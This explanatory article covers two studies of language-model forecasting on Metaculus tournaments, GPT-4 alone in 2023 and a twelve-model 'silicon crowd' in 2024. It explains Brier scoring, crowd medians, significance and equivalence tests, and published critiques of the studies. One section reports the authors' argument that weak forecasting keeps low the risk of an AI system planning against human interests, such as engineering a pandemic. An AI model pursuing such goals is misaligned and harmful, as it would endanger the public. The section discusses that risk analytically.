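# Schoenegger's studies of language-model forecasting: GPT-4 alone in 2023 and the "silicon crowd" of 2024

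## How probability forecasts are scored and compared

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to predict what comes next, and users can ask it for the probability of a future event. Two studies led by Philipp Schoenegger, then at the London School of Economics, tested how accurate such probabilities are. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a live forecasting tournament and reported that its forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50% to every question. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, took the median forecast of twelve models in a later tournament and reported that its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from a human crowd's. Both results are averages over a few dozen questions or fewer, so interpreting them requires understanding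 how forecasts are scored and how much one can conclude from so few questions.

### Live questions on Metaculus

Both tournaments ran on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. A Metaculus tournament is a set of questions with a prize pool for the most accurate forecasters. The two studies used only binary questions, which resolve yes or no. Forecasters enter a probability for each question and can revise it until the question closes. Metaculus administrators later rule on what happened.

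Each question comes with a background section, which is there to help forecasters, and a set of resolution criteria, which determine the answer used for scoring. The background normally has no bearing on that answer, and the criteria can be narrow. One question in the 2023 tournament asked whether the US House of Representatives would vote before October 1, 2023 on a resolution to remove its Speaker, Kevin McCarthy. The background explained how weak his position was. The criteria required that a Republican introduce the resolution and that the vote take place before the deadline, whatever its result. The House voted McCarthy out on October 3, so the question resolved No, and a forecaster who had read the politics correctly and given the event 90% would have scored badly.

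Metaculus also publishes a running median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. The median is the middle value. If three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%. If the user at 60% withdraws, it moves to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts, though neither user chose that number. Both studies use this published median as the human crowd's forecast. Metaculus hides it when a question first opens, partly so that early forecasts don't anchor later ones and partly because users could earn a decent score just by copying it.

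Schoenegger and Park's main argument for testing an LLM in a live forecasting tournament, rather than on an existing exam, was that it rules out memorisation of the answers. A model can do well on an exam because it has learned the subject or because its training text included the exam and its answers, and the score doesn't show which. In a live tournament, nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast, so no training text can contain it.

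The quicker alternative is a backtest, in which researchers ask about past events and try to keep the model from seeing anything written after a chosen date, but later information easily leaks in. *LEAF* (2026), which introduces a forecasting benchmark, reports that testing models on events from before their training cutoff inflated their apparent accuracy by up to 147%. Picking later events helps, but a model with web search may still find the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions and found that it let later information through on a large scale. Some leaks are hard even for a person to spot. In one example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a date-restricted search returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only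 because of what happened on January 6, 2021.

Live questions avoid these problems, but someone has to write them carefully and then wait for them to resolve. Once a question resolves, it can't be used to test later models, a drawback that *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes. Studies that rely on live questions tend to be small.

### The Brier score

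Both studies measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty in the wrong outcome on every question. Brier (1950) proposed the measure in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. His version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave scores twice as large as the modern ones.

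An 80% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average if the forecast is right as often as it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
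| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The last column gives the average score of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, meaning that events given 80% happen 80% of the time. Those 80% forecasts average 0.16 rather than 0 because one in five of the events fails to happen, and each of those misses scores 0.64. Moving from 50% forecasts to well-calibrated 60% forecasts improves the average score by only 0.01.

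Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, where lower is better. Reporting 100% gives 0.20, because there is a one-in-five chance of scoring a full 1, and reporting 50% gives 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when the honest report gives the best expected score for any belief, as it does here. Brier wrote that under this score a forecaster who reports only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, points out that the unsquared error is not proper. With that measure, the same forecaster would expect an error of 0.32 from reporting 80% and only 0.20 from reporting 100%, so exaggerating would improve the expected score.

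Metaculus ranks its users by a different proper scoring rule, based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. This rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who gives 99.9% to an event that fails to happen loses one and a half times as much as one who gave 99%, whereas their Brier scores would be almost equally bad. A tournament leaderboard and a table of Brier scores can therefore rank the same people differently.

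Both studies use a baseline score of 0.25, which a forecaster can get without any information by answering 50% to every question. This baseline is most meaningful when yes and no are about equally common, and can be easy to beat when they aren't. If only one question in ten resolves yes, a forecaster who knows only that can answer 10% every time and average 0.09. Brier made the same point about rain, and recommended that forecasters with no skill fall back on long-run climate frequencies.

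Easy questions lower everyone's Brier score, which makes scores from different tournaments hard to compare. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, contrasts asking in mid-October whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month with asking whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. Almost anyone can score near zero on the first. When Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared AI forecasting systems on a standard set of questions, differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. A Brier score of 0.15 may be poor on one set of questions and excellent on another. The safest comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions at the same time.

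### The median and the wisdom of the crowd

If three people forecast an event at 30%, 60% and 90%, and it happens, their scores are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, for an average of 0.22. The median forecast, 60%, scores 0.16. The combined forecast therefore does better than the group's members do on average, without any new information. This effect is called the wisdom of the crowd, and it occurs because individual errors point in different directions and partly cancel.

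For the mean forecast there is an exact formula behind this, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply to language models:

score of the mean forecast = average score of the members − average squared distance of the members from the mean

In the example the mean is also 60%. The members lie 30, 0 and 30 points from it, which gives (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.06, and 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16. Since a squared distance is never negative, the mean forecast's Brier score can never be worse than the members' average score. If everyone gives the same number, the second term is zero and combining the forecasts does not improve the score. Adding a wild forecaster raises the disagreement but usually raises the average error too, and the formula alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*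 (2023) warns against reading the formula as a reason to recruit people just because they disagree.

The median forecast, unlike the mean, can score worse than the individual forecasts do on average. If three people forecast 20%, 30% and 90% for an event that happens, their scores are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.01, which average 0.38. The median forecast, 30%, scores 0.49, while the mean, about 47%, scores 0.28. The median does worse here because it doesn't take into account how far the highest forecast is above 30%.

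Forecasters like the median because extreme values have little effect on it. If four people give forecasts between 85% and 92% and a fifth enters 5% by mistake, the mean drops to the low 70s while the median hardly moves. Schoenegger and colleagues used the median to combine the forecasts of their twelve models, citing a large literature in which this simple method does surprisingly well. A group of models combined this way is called an LLM ensemble or, in their phrase, a "silicon crowd".

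The mean and median don't always beat the best member of the crowd. In the first example, the person who forecast 90% scored 0.01 and the crowd scored 0.16. But nobody knows beforehand who the best member will be, and on a single question it may just be the luckiest. A bigger crowd also doesn't help much if its members all make the same mistakes. Aitchison and colleagues found that several leading models gave very similar probabilities on 113 questions, so another forecast from the same cluster added little.

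### What a significance test can settle

A forecaster who averages 0.21 has beaten the 50% baseline on the questions asked. Whether the same would happen on the next set is another matter, and the standard check is a t-test:

t = (mean score − 0.25) / (SD / √n)

Here n is the number of questions and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary from question to question. The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, roughly how much the mean would vary by chance from one set of similar questions to another. The value of t is the number of standard errors between the forecaster's mean score and the baseline, and a negative value means the forecaster did better than a forecast of 50% on every question. By convention, a result is significant if a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur less than 5% of the time for a forecaster whose true average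 was 0.25. For a few dozen questions, this requires a t above about 2 or below about −2. Papers print n − 1 in brackets after the t, so t(15) means sixteen questions.

With a mean score of 0.21, an SD of 0.16 and sixteen questions, the standard error is 0.04 and t is −1, which is not significant. With a hundred questions and the same mean and SD, t is −2.5, which is significant. With sixteen questions but an SD of 0.04, t is −4, which is also significant. The advantage over the baseline is 0.04 in all three cases, so a real advantage can fail to reach significance when there are few questions or the scores vary widely.

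Brier scores vary widely from question to question, even for a good forecaster. The forecaster above, who is right 80% of the time and always puts 80% on the answer that seems likelier, has a true average of 0.16, well below the baseline of 0.25, but scores either 0.04 or 0.64 on each question. On 28 independent questions, this forecaster has only about an even chance of beating the baseline by a statistically significant margin, because six or more misses make the result non-significant. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has no skill.

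To compare two forecasters, the same test divides the difference between their mean scores by the standard error of that difference. If both answered the same questions, it is usually better to take the difference on each question first and test those differences. For example, one forecaster might score 0.02 on an easy question and 0.42 on a hard one, while the other scores 0.06 and 0.46. Each forecaster's scores vary widely, but the gap between the two forecasters is 0.04 on both questions. Murphy recommends this paired comparison for that reason and complains that most earlier work on AI forecasting overlooked it.

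With few enough questions, a test will find no significant difference between almost any two forecasters, so such a result doesn't show that they are equally good. To argue for equality, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would still count as negligible, then runs one test to rule out that the first forecaster is worse by more than the margin and another to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. The researcher can say that the two are equal to within that margin only if both tests succeed.

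Suppose the observed difference is 0.01 and the equivalence margin is 0.05 in either direction. The difference is then 0.04 from the upper limit and 0.06 from the lower. If the standard error is 0.02, those distances are 2 and 3 standard errors. Both exceed the 1.7 or so that each one-sided test requires, so the forecasters count as equivalent. If the standard error is 0.04, the distances are 1 and 1.5 standard errors, which is too few to establish equivalence. The difference would not be significant in an ordinary t-test in either case.

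The result of an equivalence test then depends on the margin, which the researcher chooses. The calibrated 80% forecaster beats the 50% baseline by 0.09, so with enough questions and a margin of 0.10, that forecaster could be classed as equivalent to someone who answers 50% to everything.

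## GPT-4 alone in a live tournament, July to October 2023

Metaculus launched its Quarterly Cup, a three-month forecasting tournament on current events, on July 3, 2023. It drew more than 800 entrants, including novices (Metaculus, 2023). Schoenegger and Park used the tournament to test GPT-4, then a state-of-the-art LLM, which OpenAI had released in March.

### How the test worked

By the time the cup ended on October 4, Metaculus had posted 51 questions, and 843 people had forecast on at least one. Schoenegger and Park analysed only the 23 binary questions, because GPT-4 couldn't answer the other types without extra human input, which might have biased its forecasts. Participants chose which questions to answer, and typically only 37 had forecast on a question when Schoenegger and Park recorded its human median.

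The questions were about that summer's news. One was whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon, and another was whether Mohamed Bazoum, whom the army had just overthrown as president of Niger, would return to power before August 31. A few questions overlapped. For example, one was whether General Brice Oligui Nguema would be the de facto leader of Gabon on September 30, and another was whether Albert Ondo Ossa would be. Anyone who knew that the general had just taken power could get both right, so the 23 questions provide somewhat less evidence than 23 unrelated ones would.

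Schoenegger and Park used GPT-4 through its web interface, with a separate chat for each question. They told the model that it was a superforecaster, a term for someone with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They also asked it to give reasons for and against its estimate, compare the event with similar past events, and consider base rates, meaning how often events of that kind usually happen. With the superforecaster role, GPT-4 consistently answered with a probability. The other instructions drew on research linking human forecasters' accuracy to complex reasoning and the use of base rates. After these instructions, they gave GPT-4 the background section, resolution criteria and question exactly as they appeared on Metaculus. If GPT-4 answered with a range, Schoenegger and Park used the midpoint.

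GPT-4 made one forecast per question and never revised it. Human participants could update whenever they liked, but updating GPT-4's forecasts would have required a person to decide when to ask again and which news to supply. To keep the comparison fair, Schoenegger and Park used the human median from the end of the day GPT-4 made its forecast, which excluded later revisions.

GPT-4's prompt included the median human forecast for some questions, so its score does not measure its own forecasting alone. Metaculus had announced that many questions in the cup would have an extended hidden period, and on the day GPT-4 forecast, the median was visible for some questions and hidden for others. Schoenegger and Park write that they included the median "in the case of the latter", which literally means the questions where it was hidden. They probably meant "former", since they could hardly have copied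 a number that the site wasn't showing.

### The scores

| | GPT-4 | Human crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Standard deviation | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Test against the 50% baseline (0.25) | t(22) = −1.23, p = 0.23 | t(22) = −10.69, p < 0.001 |
| Forecasts on the right side of 50% | 16 of 23 | 22 of 23 |

GPT-4's p-value of 0.23 means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 23% of the time, well above the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

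Schoenegger and Park's main test, chosen in advance, instead compared GPT-4 with the crowd. The gap of 0.13 between the two averages is significant (t(44) = 3.11, p = 0.003), even though they used an unpaired test, which is usually less sensitive than a paired one. The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions.

Most of the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd comes from how often each was on the wrong side of 50%. A forecaster who always put 80% on the answer that seemed likelier would average 0.07 with 22 of 23 right, the same as the crowd, and 0.22 with 16 right, close to GPT-4's average.

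Schoenegger and Park also compared the questions where GPT-4 had the human median in its prompt with those where it didn't. Its scores on the two groups did not differ significantly (t(21) = −1.81, p = 0.085), and they took this as a sign that the poor result came from the model itself. The test is too weak to support that conclusion. If the two groups were about equal in size, a t of 1.81 implies that their average scores differed by about 0.13, which is as large as the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd. Schoenegger and Park don't report the two averages, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4 forecast better or worse when it saw the median.

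### What "no better than 50%" means

GPT-4's average of 0.20 was better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The study couldn't establish that GPT-4 would keep this advantage on other questions of the same kind.

A 95% confidence interval shows how much the data leave open. It is the range of true averages that a test at the 5% level would not reject. The standard error is 0.18 / √23, or about 0.038, and for 23 questions the interval extends about 2.07 standard errors on each side of the mean:

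0.20 ± 2.07 × 0.038 ≈ 0.12 to 0.28

These figures use the rounded mean and SD and treat the questions as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably a little greater. The study is compatible with a score of 0.12, which would make GPT-4 a good forecaster, better than a calibrated one who always says 80%. It is also compatible with a score of 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. The crowd's interval, calculated the same way, runs from about 0.04 to 0.10 and does not overlap GPT-4's.

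With 23 questions and this much variation, GPT-4 would have needed an average Brier score of about 0.17 to be significantly better than the 50% baseline, or about 0.33 to be significantly worse. The advantage it did have would have been significant if it had performed equally well over about 60 questions.

Later accounts word this result differently, starting with the authors' own. In their results section, Schoenegger and Park report that GPT-4 was not statistically distinct from the baseline of predicting 50% on every question. Their discussion section says that it "did not even outperform" the baseline, which is untrue of the averages, since GPT-4 did better by 0.05 on the 23 questions from the Quarterly Cup. In *Who is the better forecaster humans or generative AI* (2023), written for general readers, they described the forecasts as "indistinguishable from just guessing 50%". The follow-up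 paper on the twelve-model ensemble is more careful, saying that GPT-4 "did not even significantly outperform" the benchmark. But *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), a round-up of forecasting news on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises that paper more strongly, as arguing that unmodified models "do worse than predicting 50% for everything".

A score of 0.20 is still not good. Many of the questions asked whether something unusual would happen within a few weeks, such as Bazoum returning to power, Russia and Ukraine reviving the Black Sea grain deal, Ukraine retaking central Bakhmut, or Senator Bob Menendez announcing his resignation. None of these happened in time. A forecaster could comfortably beat 0.25 on such questions just by assuming that short deadlines usually pass without the event.

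### Why GPT-4 did so much worse than the crowd

Schoenegger and Park first considered whether GPT-4 was hedging by keeping its forecasts too close to 50%. They suspected the cause was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a late stage of training in which human ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. This suspicion had some support, because OpenAI reported in *GPT-4*, its announcement of the model, that the model was highly calibrated before this stage and that the later training made its calibration worse. But OpenAI also warned in the announcement that GPT-4 can be "confidently wrong in its predictions", which is the opposite of hedging.

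GPT-4's forecasts were less spread out than the crowd's, typically lying about 21 percentage points from 50%, compared with about 29 for the crowd. Schoenegger and Park reported these distances as percentages of the 50% midpoint, which gave 42% for GPT-4 and 58% for the crowd. The difference in spread was not statistically significant (p = 0.47), so they concluded that their data did not support the hedging explanation.

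With only 23 forecasts on each side, that test could easily have missed a real difference. A better argument against hedging as the explanation is that bolder forecasts would not have helped much. A forecaster who is right on 16 of 23 questions and always gives the same confidence gets the best possible score by saying 70%, which is 20 points from the middle. GPT-4's forecasts were typically almost exactly that far from the middle. Moving all of them further out would have improved its scores on the 16 questions it had right, but worsened its scores on the other seven by more in total. The crowd could be bolder without hurting its overall score because it had only one miss.

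The second explanation was GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text ends. OpenAI put this at September 2021 for the vast majority of the data, nearly two years before the tournament began. The human forecasters could read that morning's news, while GPT-4 had to rely on the Metaculus background section, which was detailed for some questions. For the question on removing Speaker McCarthy, it included the relevant House rules and a journalist's claim, only days old, to have found a draft of the motion in a Capitol bathroom. But a background section is written to introduce a question, and it doesn't follow later events or cover everything a forecaster might want to look up.

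Schoenegger and Park suggested the cutoff as a possible cause but did not test it, which would have required running GPT-4 on the same questions with more recent news, or with none. They did check whether performance differed on questions that took longer to resolve, and found no significant difference for either GPT-4 or the crowd. The study compared people who had the internet with a model that had a few paragraphs of text, so it can't show how much of the gap would remain if both had the same information.

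The comparison was also uneven because it set a single answer from GPT-4 against the median of 37 people, whose individual errors tend to cancel out. Schoenegger and Park acknowledged this objection but suggested that a model trained on text by a vast number of people may already draw on a wisdom-of-the-crowd effect when it makes one forecast. This is speculative. Even if the training text does work like a crowd, a single answer also contains some randomness, and at the default settings GPT-4 may give a different probability when asked again. Averaging repeated answers would have removed part of that error. Schoenegger and Park also reported no scores for individual participants, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4 was worse than a typical person in the tournament, only that it was worse than 37 or so people combined.

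They proposed two remedies for future work. One was to give models internet access and let them update their own forecasts. The other was to combine many LLM forecasts made with different training data, prompts and settings. The follow-up study examined the second remedy.

Schoenegger and Park also made a first attempt at combining GPT-4 with the human crowd, and reported a Brier score of 0.13 for the combination. They calculated it as a weighted average of GPT-4's score (0.20) and the crowd's (0.07), with 47% of the weight on GPT-4. Such an average has to fall between the two scores, so the combination could not have beaten the crowd, and the result is little evidence of whether GPT-4 could help human forecasters. The natural method would be to average the two forecasts on each question and then score the result. With the same weights, this would have scored 0.13 or better, because the Brier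 score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual forecasts' scores.

### The inference about AI risk

Schoenegger and Park concluded that AI systems were not yet ready to replace human experts in work that depends on good predictions, which includes much of business, policy and law. They also considered the risk that an AI system able to plan far ahead might pursue a goal incompatible with human well-being, such as engineering a pandemic. They argued that long-term planning requires accurate forecasting, so GPT-4's poor forecasts strengthened the case that the threat from an AI system planning against human interests "remains presently low".

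Poor forecasting would handicap such a system, but the tournament is weak evidence of how much. GPT-4's true score could have been anywhere from good to worse than guessing. GPT-4 was also not given recent news, which a system acting in the world could presumably look up. And a planner mostly needs to predict the consequences of its own actions, possibly over years. The tournament's questions were about public events over a few weeks, and skill at answering them may not tell us much about that ability.

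Schoenegger and Park limited the conclusion to the present. They warned against complacency because AI was advancing fast, and urged continued monitoring of how well AI systems forecast. The premise no longer holds for the best systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that Metaculus' professional forecasters no longer had a significant lead over a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark.

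## Twelve models in a live tournament, October 2023 to January 2024

Metaculus ran another three-month tournament from October 2023 to January 2024, and Schoenegger and colleagues used it to test a crowd of LLMs. The team now included Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the first superforecasters. They hypothesized that single models had done worse than human crowds partly because they lacked the wisdom-of-the-crowd effect, and that combining enough different models might therefore close the gap.

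### How the ensemble worked

The 31 binary questions ranged from the war in Gaza to air quality in Delhi. They included whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before 2024 and whether NASA would re-establish communications with the Voyager 1 probe by then. Metaculus users, including one of the study's authors, wrote the questions, and Metaculus staff reviewed them.

The twelve models ranged from GPT-4 down to two with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Three could search the internet: GPT-4 with Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and Cohere's Coral. The crowd was less varied than twelve unrelated models would have been. GPT-4 appeared twice, with and without Bing. Google's PaLM 2 appeared both by itself and as the model behind Bard, and Solar-0-70B was a variant of Meta's Llama-2-70B.

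Schoenegger and colleagues asked each model every question three times, within 48 hours of the question opening, using public web interfaces at their default settings. The prompt closely resembled the one GPT-4 received in 2023, but it did not include the human median. The team worded the prompt to get consistent output from all twelve models rather than the most accurate forecasts.

Three answers from twelve models on 31 questions would make 1,116 forecasts, and they collected 1,007. Some interfaces failed, Coral and Qwen-7B-Chat declined some questions, and the team stopped using Bard on December 6 because Google had begun replacing the model behind it. The ensemble's forecast was the median of the answers they did get, usually more than 30 per question. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe it as the median of the models' own medians, which would normally give a similar number.)

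For the human crowd's forecast, the team used the Metaculus median at the end of the same day, or at the end of the question's second day if the models had forecast on its first. The paper's abstract compares the ensemble with 925 human forecasters, but that figure counts everyone who entered at least one forecast in the tournament, not the number who contributed to each median. In the Quarterly Cup, that number had been far smaller than the total. Metaculus was still hiding the median from its users on 15 of the 31 questions when the team collected the forecasts.

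### The scores

| | LLM ensemble | Human crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Best and worst score on one question | 0.04 and 0.49 | 0.00 and 0.77 |
| Questions with the better score (one tie) | 11 | 19 |
| Test against the 50% baseline (0.25) | t(30) = −2.35, p = 0.026 | t(30) ≈ −1.8, p ≈ 0.09 |

The average scores of the ensemble and the human crowd do not differ significantly (t(60) = 0.19, p = 0.85). The ensemble's lead over the 50% baseline is significant, even after correction for testing several hypotheses. The human crowd's average was slightly better, but a calculation from the published figures shows that its lead over the baseline is not significant, because its scores varied more from question to question.

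The human crowd's scores varied more because its forecasts were more extreme. The ensemble's scores imply that it never forecast above 80% or below 20%. The human crowd was nearly certain and right on several questions, but it also made two large mistakes. One question asked whether the US Supreme Court would decide before January 1 whether to hear a case about presidential immunity. The crowd's score implies a forecast of about 12%, but on December 22 the Court decided not to take the case yet. The other asked whether a major shipping company would announce a return to the Red Sea before 2024. The crowd put this at about 20%, but Maersk announced one on December 24. The ensemble gave these events 70% and 65%.

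Without those two questions, the human crowd would have averaged about 0.15 and the ensemble still about 0.20. Since two questions can move an average by 0.04, a near-tie is weak evidence that the forecasters are equally good. The two questions should still count, because the crowd got them wrong and it would be unfair to drop a forecaster's worst questions after the fact.

The standard error of the difference is about 0.04, so the data are compatible with the ensemble being anywhere from 0.07 better than the human crowd to 0.09 worse. A paired comparison gives almost the same standard error, because the two crowds' scores on individual questions were nearly unrelated.

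### The equivalence test and FutureSearch's objection

Schoenegger and colleagues argued that the two crowds were equally accurate using an equivalence test they had not registered in advance. They set the margin at half a standard deviation, or 0.081, which is conventionally a "medium" effect. The difference between the crowds was significantly inside the margin on both sides (t(60) = 2.16 and −1.78, where the thresholds are about ±1.67).

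Schoenegger and colleagues thank Lawrence Phillips and Peter Mühlbacher for helping to find and correct an error in the original code for the equivalence test. Phillips co-founded FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, and Mühlbacher is its vice-president for research. The error affected only the equivalence test, not the preregistered comparisons.

In September 2024, FutureSearch published a critique of this paper and three others on the forum LessWrong. It disclosed a commercial interest, since much of its work would be obsolete if simple systems built on LLMs could forecast at a superhuman level. Its main objection to the silicon-crowd paper was that the equivalence margin, 0.081, was too wide. The human crowd scored 0.19, so any forecaster scoring up to 0.271 falls within the margin, including one who answers 50% to everything and scores 0.25. By the same standard,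 a forecaster who knew every answer in advance would be equivalent to one who gave about 72% to everything that happened and 28% to everything that didn't. FutureSearch also pointed out that Tetlock's superforecasters would count as equivalent to the participants in their forecasting project as a whole. The superforecasters' combined forecasts had scored 0.146, against 0.195 for all participants, a gap well within the margin.

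A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would have been inside the margin but would still have failed the test, which requires being inside it by a statistically significant amount. Such a forecaster would have been 0.06 worse than the human crowd. That is only 0.02 inside the margin, less than one standard error with 31 questions. With the same averages over a little more than 200 questions, the test would have classed constant 50% forecasts as equivalent to the human crowd's, which is absurd.

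FutureSearch also called the margin incompatible with the paper's finding that the ensemble beat the baseline. The two results don't strictly conflict, because a difference can be statistically detectable and still fall within the margin. But it is hard to treat a 0.05 lead over the baseline as evidence of useful forecasting while treating a 0.08 difference between two crowds as negligible.

With this sample, the ensemble would have failed an equivalence test with a stricter margin of 0.07. Given how much the scores varied, the study would have needed about a thousand questions to have a good chance of establishing equivalence within 0.02.

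In the published paper, Schoenegger and colleagues concede much of this. They call the bounds wide, write that they are "unable to identify a narrow null effect", and describe the small number of questions as a substantial limitation. They accepted that limitation so they could test the models on live questions alongside human forecasters. They still conclude that the ensemble can "rival" the human crowd, which is a stronger claim than the tournament supports. The tournament didn't detect a difference, but it would probably have missed a human lead of 0.05.

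FutureSearch also complained that nine of the twelve models could not look anything up, so their median would usually miss recent developments. This suggests that a better system could beat the ensemble, but it doesn't invalidate the ensemble's score. The models forecast within two days of each question opening, when the background section was still fresh. GPT-4 scored 0.16 with Bing and 0.15 without it, so search as the models then used it gave no visible advantage.

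### The ensemble against its own members

The individual models' scores show how much combining their forecasts helped. Each score is based on the median of the model's three answers. The calibration index measures how far stated probabilities were from the actual frequency of events. Lower is better for both the score and the index.

| Forecaster | Internet access | Mean Brier score | Calibration index |
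|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| GPT-4 with Bing | Yes | 0.16 | 0.088 |
| Bard (PaLM 2) | Yes | 0.19 | 0.071 |
| **LLM ensemble** | | **0.20** | **0.041** |
| Falcon-180B | No | 0.21 | 0.027 |
| Claude 2 | No | 0.21 | 0.082 |
| Solar-0-70B | No | 0.22 | 0.081 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 0.23 | 0.068 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 0.24 | 0.080 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | No | 0.24 | 0.055 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | No | 0.25 | 0.106 |
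| Llama-2-70B | No | 0.25 | 0.071 |
| Coral | Yes | 0.38 | 0.212 |

The ensemble did better than nine of its twelve members. It also did better than their average score of about 0.23, as one would expect at a minimum from combining forecasts. About half of the improvement over the average is due to Coral, whose score was far worse than any other model's. The other eleven averaged about 0.21.

GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than both the ensemble and the human crowd. Calculated from the published figures, its average was about five standard errors below the score for always forecasting 50%, a much clearer improvement on that baseline than the ensemble's. GPT-4 was already one of the leading models when the tournament began, so a user could have chosen it without hindsight. Asking it three times and ignoring the other eleven models would have produced more accurate forecasts on these questions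 than the ensemble did. This also weakens the practical case for the ensemble. Schoenegger and colleagues put its cost at perhaps $1 per forecast, far less than a human tournament, but asking one model would have cost even less.

GPT-4 scored better than the ensemble, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08, or 0.46 after correcting for twelve comparisons). No other model differed significantly from the ensemble after the correction either. GPT-4's score still leaves the paper's central idea with little support. If the aim was to show that a crowd of models can do what a single model can't, the score is a counterexample.

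As further evidence for the crowd, Schoenegger and colleagues report that the ensemble's score was above the 50th percentile of individual forecasts on 19 of the 31 questions. This can't show a wisdom-of-crowds effect, because the median forecast on a single question always has the median score. Forecasts closer to the outcome always score better, so sorting them by score gives the same order as sorting them by probability, or exactly the reverse. The median's rank moves away from the 50th percentile mainly because many models gave the same round number. A median can do better than most of its members only over several questions, when models that are right about one are wrong about another.

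Schoenegger and colleagues became more cautious about the crowd effect. In a preprint, they wrote that the wisdom of the crowd "also applies to the silicon context", and cited as evidence that only three models outperformed the median. In the published version, they wrote that they could not provide evidence that the ensemble outperformed its members, possibly because there were too few questions. They also changed "Match Human Crowd Accuracy" in the first preprint's title to "Rival Human Crowd Accuracy".

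### Leaning towards yes

The models' forecasts averaged 57%, with a median of 60%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. More than two-thirds of the 1,007 forecasts were above 50%. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this with acquiescence bias, people's tendency to favour "yes" when answering questionnaires, whatever the question.

They report that the average forecast is significantly above 50%, with a t of 86.20. That number appears to come from a units error, because testing forecasts on a scale of 0 to 100 against 0.5 produces it. Tested against 50, the published mean and SD give a t of about 11. Even that is too high, since the test treats more than 30 answers to the same question as independent. The forecasts still clearly lean towards yes, but the statistical evidence is much weaker than the printed figure suggests.

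Its cause is less clear. A model might give a probability of 60% because it tends to agree with whatever a question proposes, or because it overestimates how often newsworthy things happen. Asking each question and its opposite would separate these explanations. For example, the tournament asked whether Mike Johnson would remain Speaker of the House until 2024, and the team could also have asked the models whether he would lose the post before then. A model with acquiescence bias would give the two outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

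The lean made the ensemble less accurate on some questions and more accurate on others. It gave a 60% chance to George Weah winning re-election as president of Liberia, which he lost, and 60% to NASA regaining contact with Voyager 1 before January 1, which the human crowd had almost ruled out. It also gave 60% to the president of Harvard or MIT announcing a departure before 2024, but Harvard's president did not resign until January 2. The same lean may partly explain the ensemble's success on the Supreme Court and Red Sea questions, since it often forecast 60% to 70%.

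The models also favoured round numbers, as people do. They answered 50% 38 times and never answered 49% or 51%. According to the frequency table in the preprint by Schoenegger and colleagues, 40% of all forecasts were 60%, 65% or 70%.

To measure calibration, Schoenegger and colleagues sorted forecasts into bins and found the gap between the average forecast in each bin and the share of those events that happened. They then squared the gaps and averaged them, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. The ensemble's index of 0.041 corresponds to a typical gap of about 20 percentage points. They call this poor calibration and describe the ensemble as overconfident, meaning that its probabilities were higher than the rate at which the events happened. The ensemble never gave a probability above 80%, so it was not overconfident in the everyday sense.

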